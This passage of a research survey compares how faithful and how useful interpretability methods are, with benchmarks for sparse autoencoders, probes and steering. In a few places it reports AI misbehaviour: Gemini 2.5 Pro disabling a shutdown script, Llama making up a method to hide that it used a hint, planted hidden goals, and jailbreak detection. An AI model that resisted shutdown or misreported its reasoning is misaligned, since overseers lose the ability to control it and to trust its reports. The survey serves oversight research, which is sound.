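*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) compared the faithfulness of image heat maps with how much the maps helped people learn how an image classifier makes its decisions. Each of the 1,150 participants studied five images with the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new ones, and did this three times. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests. The utility score is the accuracy of people who had studied maps divided by the accuracy of people who had not, combined over the three tests.

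Six heat-map methods were tested on three tasks. In the first, a classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. After the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of the classifier's decisions, compared with 62.9 per cent for people without maps. Grad-CAM's utility score was 1.34. The second task used two families of leaves that laypeople can't tell apart, and the best utility score was 1.13. In the third, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method did better than showing no map.

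Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by erasing the pixels that an attribution map ranked as most important and recording how far the classifier's confidence fell. They describe the relation between this score and usefulness as weak and possibly negative. The least useful methods were among the most faithful on the husky and leaf datasets.

The erasure test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because erased pixels must be replaced with something, and the test favours methods that use the same replacement themselves. The ranking of methods by usefulness also depended on the task. Of the 15 pairs that the six methods form, five were ranked the same way on the husky and leaf tasks and seven in opposite ways, with three ties, so no single ranking by faithfulness could have matched both tasks.

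Colin's team showed a control group maps computed from the image alone, without the classifier. On the huskies and the leaves, these maps helped less than those from any of the six methods. Faithfulness therefore seems to have mattered in that a map needed some connection to the classifier, but maps that scored as more faithful on the erasure test weren't more helpful.

Colin and colleagues found that the visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor of when maps fail. This fits Rudin's complaint about the husky and flute maps. Even if a map correctly highlights a fox's ears, the reader doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour determined the classification.

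### Why a better copy can be a worse tool

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures. To measure reconstruction, they replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's copy, checked how much worse the model predicted text, and scored the copy in the same way as a circuit. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 with the layer's activations set to zero, and is 2.4 with the SAE's copy. The copy then scores (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.95.

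Three measures concern single features: whether a language model can label them, whether a few of them are enough to detect a known concept (sparse probing), and whether a feature is missing from cases it ought to cover. The other four test what happens when someone changes the features:

- Unlearning suppresses features linked to hazardous biology. The model should then fail questions on that subject and still answer others.
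- Spurious correlation removal automates the experiment by Marks and colleagues with professors and nurses, deleting a fixed number of features to remove a bias from a classifier.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features linked to one class and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work.
- RAVEL tries to change one fact about a city, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

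The SAEs' rankings on reconstruction did not reliably match their rankings on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy, reconstructed worse than two of the simpler designs, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures, including the removal of spurious correlations. Enlarging the SAEs from about 4,000 features to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction for every design, but made spurious correlations harder to remove for most of them. Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage in removing spurious correlations on the much smaller Pythia model, perhaps because it represents the relevant concepts less well.

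Part of the reason is that SAE training also rewards few active features. Everything red is coloured, so an accurate dictionary could contain the features "coloured" and "red", and a red object would activate both. Another could contain "coloured but not red" and a "red" feature that also encodes being coloured. Both can reproduce the activations equally well, but the second needs only one active feature for a red object, so training favours it. Someone who deletes the feature that looks like "coloured" will then find that the model still detects red things. Karvonen and colleagues measure this fault, which they call feature absorption, in features for the first letter of words. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason.

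They also describe an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited features of which only one is active at a time. It could keep a separate feature for every activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, but the features would reveal nothing about how the model represents anything.

### Probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks

An accurate reconstruction can also omit the information its user needs. Suppose that whether a prompt is harmful accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations. An SAE that captures 95 per cent of the variation might capture none of that 1 per cent.

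Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on this task in 2025 and published their notes as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new jailbreaks unlike the training prompts. The team had expected SAEs to help because, although an SAE can't add information that the activations lack, a probe limited to a few meaningful features might be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

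Linear probes on raw activations were reportedly nearly perfect, and probes on SAE features did worse. Smith and colleagues cited this result and parallel work as their reason for giving basic SAE research lower priority for the time being, several months before the DeepMind team announced its wider shift to pragmatic work.

A single task is weak evidence against a whole technique, but other tests gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones when data was scarce, labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. SAEs at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the team then matched those results with simple methods. Newer SAE designs have steadily reduced reconstruction error, but in a companion post, *Takeaways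 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team warns that this error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks, detection and steering. For detection, a method has to tell passages that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from passages that don't. For steering, it has to make the model bring the concept into its answers. The team used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and had a language model write 144 training examples for each concept.

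Another language model marked each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), whether it responded to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of these marks:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" whatever the user asked. Wu and colleagues cite several groups as finding that stronger control over a model tends to damage its other abilities. These groups include Bhalla and others, who proposed evaluating interpretability methods by intervention.

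Nine methods did both jobs. A detection score of 0.5 is what guessing would give.

| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
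| Direction trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT, the main direction among differences between pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main direction of variation in the activations | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering, though it requires no explanation of how the model works internally. Methods that retrain the model came second in the table.

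The two rankings agree only slightly. The two scores put 22 of the 36 pairs of methods in the same order and 14 in opposite orders, so Kendall's coefficient is (22 − 14) / 36, or about 0.22. Nine of the 14 disagreements involve the linear probe or the direction trained only to steer, both of which detected concepts well but steered badly.

The two SAE rows give the most controlled comparison, because they use the same SAEs and differ only in how the team chose the feature. Choosing it by labelled examples rather than by its published label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157, so the feature that tracked the concept more accurately was no better at producing it.

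Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAEs' poor results to the labels, which were written by a language model and often described particular words but missed broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by using supervision to select and label the features. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a retraining method that scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, so the choice and labelling of features seem to account for much of the gap. But SAEs that need supervision lose the advantage of working without labelled data.

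In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Their interpretability score grades the features' labels, so it measures how faithful a label is to its feature, not how faithful the SAE is to the network. The Kendall coefficient between this score and AxBench's steering score was 0.298, which means that the SAE with the better labels was also better at steering in about 65 of every 100 pairs.

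The coefficient varied widely around this average, from 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, to −0.22 for those with about 520. When Wang and colleagues selected the features with the strongest effect on the model's next word, steering improved by 52.5 per cent over the best earlier way of choosing features, but the relation with interpretability fell to about zero. This near-zero result needs caution because the procedure, as they describe it, compares interpretability with the gain from selecting features, and an SAE that already steers well may have less to gain.

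### A benchmark that measures only faithfulness

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers circuits and causal variables, the intermediate quantities that a network supposedly computes. Its tasks are the "Mary and John" sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

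The circuit part measures how much the behavior of a method's circuits, taken at many sizes, differs from that of the whole model, so a score of 0 means no difference. On the Mary and John sentences in Llama, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best methods scored 0.01. On the harder science questions, the best score was 0.18.

The causal-variable part uses interchange interventions, the kind of swap that Méloux and colleagues tried on their XOR network. For a multiple-choice question, one variable is the position of the right answer. On the easier science questions in Gemma, a supervised search for directions predicted the outcome of a swap 76 per cent of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63 per cent for choosing among single neurons and 54 per cent for choosing among SAE features. Mueller and colleagues call this lead unsurprising, since the supervised search trains its directions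 on the score itself. No method convincingly found the "carry the one" of two-digit addition, perhaps because the models don't add that way.

MIB does not measure any use beyond this. Mueller and colleagues say that it helps researchers learn which methods are best in general, "regardless of downstream application". Its closest test to a practical task is its version of RAVEL, where a method has to change the continent a model assigns to a city without changing the country or language. MIB counts success as faithfulness, because the features behave as the variable should, but someone who wanted to edit the model would find the same result useful. SAEBench also uses RAVEL, to measure whether features keep concepts apart. One experiment can measure both faithfulness and usefulness, at least for controlled changes to a model.

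Later entries improved on MIB's first results, but the benchmark still measures the same things. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition run on MIB, reports that teams found better circuits by combining several methods and by discarding components whose effects were unstable. Non-linear methods did much better at finding causal variables, but this result needs care because Sutter's non-linear maps easily fitted an algorithm to random networks. MIB offers some protection because it scores submissions on private questions. For the Mary and John task, those questions use names that are absent from the public data, which is the kind of test that revealed the problem with Sutter's maps.

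MIB and AxBench also roughly agree about SAEs. In both, directions learned from labelled examples can clearly beat SAE features, whether the benchmark scores faithful swaps or steering. But both benchmarks supply labelled examples of the concept they test, which favours methods that can learn from them.

### Scoring SAEs against a known answer

If two scores disagree, at least one of them may be a poor measure. It is hard to tell which with a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), Makelov and others got round this in 2024 by using labelled data to build a dictionary for the Mary and John task, which they could compare with SAEs. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, went further and made artificial activations from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on them, measured how closely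 each SAE's features matched the known ones, and checked whether the SAEs with the closest matches scored highest on artificial versions of three SAEBench tests.

The table gives the agreement as a rank correlation. Like Kendall's coefficient, it runs from −1 to 1, but the two are not directly comparable. Each setting is the number of features a test uses or deletes.

| Test | Fewest features | Middle setting | Most features |
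|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Removing a spurious correlation (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| Disturbing one class only (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Truer features generally scored higher at detecting concepts. The figures in that row are for concepts that combine a feature the SAEs had room to learn with one they did not. The last row is less encouraging than it looks, because the test's scores matched the truth even more closely on features the SAEs were too small to contain, where Chanin expected no relation.

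The strangest result is in the middle row, where Chanin's perfect dictionary, made of the real features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even with ten deletions. This is probably due to a flaw in the test rather than a case where a true explanation is less useful than a false one. In a perfect dictionary, a single feature carries the spurious concept, so deleting that feature is enough. The other nine deletions remove something else, possibly including the concept the classifier is supposed to use. Someone who wanted to remove the bias would stop after the first. Chanin advises researchers to stop using this test and the one in the last row.

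His checks on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, also found a lot of noise. When he scored one SAE five times on the last test, deleting 50 features, the scores averaged 0.094, and he calculated that a difference between two SAEs would have to exceed 0.083 to be reliable. With 500 deletions, both tests gave lower scores as training went on, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

Chanin also compared the SAEBench measures with one another. Their rankings correlated at 0.44 across SAEs with very different designs, but at 0.08 across variants of one design. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish those variants with any confidence, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. A team that runs such a benchmark once to pick the best of several similar SAEs may be choosing at random.

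### Why the rankings agree so weakly

Noise makes a relation look weaker than it is. If a is the share of the variation in one score that reflects real differences between methods, and b is the same share for the other score, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(a × b)

If half of the variation in each score were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. The coefficient of 0.298 that Wang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a much stronger relation. But random noise could make a strong positive relation look negative only by chance in a small sample. Each AxBench score is an average over 2,000 tests, so noise also can't plausibly explain why the linear probe was among the three best methods at detecting concepts but nearly the worst at steering.

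Easy tasks also hide differences in faithfulness. In AxBench, a classifier that only counted words, without reading any activations, scored 0.914 at detection, higher than SAE features chosen by label. In Chanin's artificial data, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy when the test allowed 16 features, which left more faithful SAEs almost no room to do better, although the SAEs' match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

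AxBench's steering task is also easy because the experimenter knows the concept beforehand and the model already understands a request to mention, for example, the Golden Gate Bridge, so a prompt is enough. Wu and colleagues point out that their supervised methods need to know the concept in advance, whereas SAEs can find concepts that nobody has named. An auditor looking for an unknown fault, like the one behind Claude's Russian replies, doesn't know the concept in advance either. A benchmark that starts with a list of concepts can't measure how well a method finds unknown ones.

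Chanin mentions a result that defenders of SAEs would find harder to attribute to easy tasks alone. In a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and others, SAEs with random features matched trained ones at producing features that a language model could label, detecting concepts and making causal edits. Either those tests are too weak to detect what training adds, or training adds less than people thought.

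Some of the disagreement would probably remain even with better measures and harder tasks, because detecting and steering depend on different facts about a network. The toy network's first unit, for example, holds x but has no effect on the output. Similarly, a label can describe perfectly when a feature is active and still not help someone change what the model writes.

This would also explain why one faithful measurement did predict steering. Wang and colleagues chose features by amplifying each one and recording how much the model's confidence in its next word changed. A feature's label may also be true, but this measurement concerns the feature's effects, which steering relies on. The success is modest because the measured effect is closely related to the one it predicts. A broader test would score each method's faithfulness separately for what its features respond to and what they cause,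 then check which score predicts each use.

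## Can one standard combine faithfulness and usefulness?

Choosing an explanation method by faithfulness or usefulness alone is risky, because a method that scores well on faithfulness may be a poor tool and a useful one may work for reasons nobody has checked. Several groups have therefore proposed standards that consider both. Some would change how researchers test explanations or report the results. Others would change the network so that its explanations are faithful from the start.

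### Predictions that could have failed

Google DeepMind's team argues that proxy tasks can test understanding directly, contrary to the common complaint that they measure only narrow skills. Researchers derive an untested prediction from their explanation and then test it. They might look for the smallest change to a prompt that should stop a behaviour, build an input that should fool the model, or predict the effect of an ablation. The team's own example is the claim that refusal depends on a single direction, which researchers can use to predict what will happen if they remove that direction.

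An explanation passes such a test by being right about the network, and the result is often something people can use. How much a success shows depends on the alternatives, though. In the team's shutdown investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped disabling the script once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers began by thinking it equally likely that the model was confused and that it had a hidden drive to keep running. After the change to the prompt, a confused model would comply 95 per cent of the time and a driven one 80 per cent. When the model complies in a single run, the chance that it was confused becomes

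0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent

which is hardly more than the 50 per cent they started with. They would learn more by removing the maths problems, so that the model had no conflicting instructions but could still disable the script. If a confused model would then leave the script alone 95 per cent of the time and a driven one only 10 per cent, seeing the model leave it alone would raise the chance of confusion to 0.95 / 1.05, or about 90 per cent. An explanation therefore gains most from a prediction that its rivals get wrong, and researchers have to think of the rivals first.

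The team also counts the game in which auditors search for a planted goal as a test of understanding. The game is a good benchmark because the people who planted the goal can score the answer, but an auditor can win with an unfaithful explanation. For example, the natural language autoencoder that found the motive in the Haiku model may have drawn on its own memory of the invented Oxford study.

### Comparing usefulness with a null model and a baseline

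A tool can also look useful by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can mislead if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty. A benchmark also needs a simple baseline to show what people could achieve without the tool.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three groups of 40 auditors each look for a planted fault. Six succeed unaided, 14 succeed with explanations of the model, and 10 succeed with explanations that really describe a different model. The tool seems to have helped eight more people, but irrelevant explanations helped four more, perhaps by making auditors work more slowly or try more prompts. The remaining gap, 35 per cent against 25, has a standard error of

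√(0.35 × 0.65 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.10

so it is about as large as chance alone would often produce. To tell a real difference of this size from luck, the researchers would need about 160 auditors in each group.

Auditors can't interview a language model with random weights, because it produces gibberish, so they need a milder null. *Dead Salmons* lists options such as shuffling the labels, randomising a single block of layers, rotating a layer's activations at random, or using a partly trained copy. Several take no more computing than running the model once. The choice of null also determines what a test shows. When probes read parts of speech from the language model BERT, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on randomised copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words themselves, but training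 did not detectably add to it there.

Comparisons with simple baselines have already changed some conclusions. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, the best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better.

These comparisons make a claim of usefulness more trustworthy, but they do not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map whose random highlights look sensible only when the model is right. This map would beat both the baseline and a null that shuffled the maps among the inputs, even though it is wrong about which words the model used. *Dead Salmons* also leaves studies of human understanding out of its framework, because they measure what the reader understands and not how well the explanation matches the system.

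### Training a tool to explain

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind predictive concept decoders, tries to combine the standards in a different way. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 post that responds to both Google DeepMind's team and Leo Gao, he proposes training an AI assistant on a task that it could not do well without learning something about another network's internals. The assistant would understand the network as fully as Gao hopes people will, and its answers would be practical because people could check many of them. To connect its answers to that understanding, the assistant has to pass what it knows through a narrow channel that people can read.

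Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such an assistant for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It works as follows:

1. Llama reads a text, and an encoder takes its activations at layer 15. The encoder scores each token's activation against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 with the highest scores.
2. The encoder turns those 16 scores back into a vector and inserts it into the decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition. The decoder never sees the original activations.
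3. In the first stage of training, the two learn together from web pages cut into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third.
4. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

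The encoder never sees the question, so it can't tailor its concepts to the answer. A separate automated system then labels the concepts.

On two attributes left out of training, gender and age, the decoder eventually matched LatentQA, a similar tool that reads the activations without a bottleneck. Huang and colleagues then tested it on jailbreaks by asking variants of "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" One jailbreak hides a harmful request in a story about a dream. The decoder recognised the request in 50 per cent of these cases, and every other method did so in less than 30 per cent. But on a more complicated jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate. They tried three wordings of the question and kept the best for each method, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

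In another test, the user asked Llama for a particular prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it usually made up a clever method. The decoder was much more likely to mention the hint. Here too, it did best without the bottleneck, the part that people can inspect. More training narrowed the gap between the two versions, but the concepts' interpretability scores began to level off at around 100 million training tokens.

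The bottleneck limits what reaches the decoder, which is a real advantage for anyone who wants to trace an answer back to 16 labelled concepts per token. It does not guarantee that the answer is faithful. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, so the choice alone could carry up to 196 bits per token. Identifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17. The encoder therefore has room to pass on the text itself in a kind of code, and the decoder, which is a capable language model, could answer by reading the text. The first stage of training does not discourage this, because it rewards the decoder for predicting the rest of the web page and not what Llama would write. (The team tried the second target and got slightly worse results.)

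That possibility weakens the evidence from both tests, because the hint and the harmful request were in the user's messages, and the decoder read activations from those messages. A decoder that only recovered the message could report the hint without detecting whether Llama had used it. Adding cases in which Llama received a hint and ignored it would show whether the decoder detects the hint's use or only its presence.

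The team's most interesting finding raises the same doubt. Llama refuses harmful requests and usually gives the user's safety as its reason. When the team asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. On 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues admit that it is hard to test experimentally why a model refused, but treat the label as independent support. The label does suggest that legal matters are represented in the activations. But most of the requests were for help with crimes, so a legal concept would probably be active whatever made Llama refuse.

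Their other example is better supported. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates or times about 30 per cent of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers had already suppressed neurons related to dates and found that this corrected the errors. That intervention, not the bottleneck, showed that the concept mattered. Steinhardt's proposal allows for this, since he also suggests training assistants to predict the results of interventions or to make claims that people can test.

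### Networks that people can read

A different approach is to train the network itself to be understandable, as Rudin recommended. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the sparse models that Gao cites as evidence of progress in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

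They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that worked with everything else ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

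Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The faithful explanation revealed a fault that nobody was looking for, which is the kind of result Google DeepMind's team asks of a proxy task. The ordinary models may not use the same mechanism, but their mistake gives researchers a reason to check.

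Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao's team doubts that they will ever match the most capable models. One way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When the researchers changed the sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker in a second task. The team hopes to build sparse models that reproduce a large model's behaviour on narrow subjects, such as deception, to support safety cases.

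Even these circuits do not meet their makers' own standard for full faithfulness. Gao's team says that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. The team's circuits for harder tasks also spread concepts over several nodes that have other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain surviving weights one at a time. It reports success for a substantial fraction of them, far more than in ordinary models, although the same weight can play different roles across many circuits.

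### Faithful at one point in the network

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs chose a constraint that has much smaller drawbacks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it meets two conditions for a stated set of interventions. The explanation must predict the effect of each intervention to within a set tolerance (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for those interventions (validity). Deleting a word to see whether it mattered fails the validity condition if the model was not trained on text with gaps, because its response may show only how it handles unfamiliar input.

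Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to write by filling in masked tokens, so it has seen many gaps. The team also inserted a layer of named concepts just before the step that scores each possible next token. The score for a token y is an exact sum,

ℓ(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + ρ(y)

where each φ is one concept's contribution and ρ is the part that no concept explains. Suppose the score for "loan" is 5, made up of 2 from "banking", 1.5 from "housing" and 1.5 left over. Removing "banking" must lower the score to 3, and running the model would give exactly that. To train this layer, the team built a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens.

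Madsen's team reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison does not separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. More direct evidence comes from many smaller models trained with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. The layer made the models slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. These are the developer's own measurements, but if they hold up, they answer part of Google DeepMind's doubt that interpretable models could ever be efficient enough.

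They answer only part of it because the guarantee covers much less of the network. Gao's team constrains every weight, while Madsen's team constrains only the last step, so the layers that decide how active "banking" should be remain as hard to read as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to have made the whole model understandable. Knowing that "banking" raised the score for "loan" is still useful, because a developer can turn the concept down without retraining. But it would not show whether the model had brought up banking to answer the user's question or for some other purpose.

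A concept's name can also be wrong when the explanation has agreement and validity. Madsen's team calls this concept leakage, and gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that carries information about gender as well. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down, but would mislead anyone who relied on its name to check the model for bias. The team therefore also requires that the explained variables be part of the computation, that their descriptions be accurate, and that the variables together account for a stated share of the output. Only the accuracy of the descriptions depends on human judgement, and the architecture can't guarantee it.

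### Checking claims from outside

None of these designs helps if researchers misreport what they found, or if later work overturns it and nobody notices. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people could post replications, failed attempts and objections too small for a paper, and revise them at any time. The most useful practices would become guidelines. For example, an auditor would check whether a feature that supposedly represents a concept responds to all the cases it should, since feature absorption can leave gaps.

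A record of what each claim depends on is the part most relevant to combining the two standards. Suppose a company claims that a monitor will catch deception, and records that this claim depends on a probe that reads "deception" from activations, which was tested in one experiment with planted lies. If someone shows that the probe responds to stilted wording instead, everyone relying on the monitor would learn that the claim has lost its support, even if the monitor's benchmark score has not changed.

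The proposal is modelled on medicine, where the GRADE system rates how certain a body of evidence is. Medicine settled on such systems after long experience, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about what a good experiment looks like. Lan's team says nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tried and refined it, and warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The proposal also needs many people to do careful work that rarely leads to a publication. Nobody has yet tested whether audited claims hold up better than others.

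Reliable auditing would also let developers judge models by how they reach their answers. If they could have trusted such explanations, they would have rejected the X-ray networks for relying on side markers before the problem appeared at new hospitals. But a wrong explanation might lead them to reject a sound network.

### Adding up two scores

Even with good tests of faithfulness and usefulness, people need a rule for choosing between methods that have a score for each. In an invented example, a tracing method for explaining a language model correctly predicts the effect of 90 per cent of interventions, and auditors who use it find 40 per cent of planted faults. A describing method correctly predicts only 50 per cent, but auditors who use it find 80 per cent of the faults.

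With equal weights, a weighted sum gives both methods 0.65. A weight on faithfulness above one half favours the tracing method and a lower one favours the describing method, so whoever sets the weight decides which method wins. The result depends just as much on how the scores are scaled, and reasonable corrections to the scale can change the winner. Suppose unaided auditors find 20 per cent of the faults, and we score usefulness as the share of the possible improvement over that baseline that each method delivers. The usefulness scores become 0.25 for the tracing method and 0.75 for the describing method, and the describing method wins by 0.625 to 0.575. If guessing would predict a quarter of the interventions and we also correct the faithfulness scores in the same way, they become 0.87 and 0.33, and the tracing method wins by 0.56 to 0.54.

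A weighted sum also lets a gain in usefulness offset any loss of faithfulness, so the standard itself would permit the crowding out that Yogesh fears.

One standard could set a minimum level of faithfulness, so that researchers discard every method below it and choose the most useful of the rest. The choice then depends on the minimum, since researchers would choose the describing method at 0.5 but the tracing method at 0.6, where the describing method is excluded. Faithfulness scores also change with the method of ablation, so they are too unstable for any particular minimum to mean much. The rule also fails under the strictest tests that Gao mentions in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, because any minimum above zero would exclude every existing method.

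The remaining option is to set requirements by the claim that someone wants to make, in the spirit of the table of uses given earlier. The same invented methods then get different verdicts:

| Claim | Requirement (invented) | Tracing method | Describing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a good place to look for a fault" | Auditors find more faults than the 20 per cent they find unaided, and can check each suggestion | Passes, with 40 per cent | Passes, with 80 per cent |
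| "Removing this part will stop the behaviour" | Correct predictions for at least 85 per cent of interventions | Passes, with 90 per cent | Fails, with 50 per cent |
| "This model has no hidden fault" | At least 99 per cent of faults found, including natural ones | Fails, with 40 per cent | Fails, with 80 per cent |

Unlike a ranking by total score, this rule can reject both methods. It also shows that faithfulness and usefulness are not always separate requirements, since the use in the second claim is predicting interventions. For the third claim, the share of planted faults found is the more relevant number, but whether the method does as well on natural faults depends partly on why it finds the planted ones, which is a question about faithfulness.

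Requirements that vary with the claim are harder to administer. A benchmark that followed them would need a column for each kind of claim and would have no overall winner. Researchers would also have a reason to state a modest claim, meet its requirement, and let readers assume a stronger one. The loose wording that Joshi and colleagues found already allows this. Someone other than the researchers would have to check that the claim people act on is the one that met its requirement.
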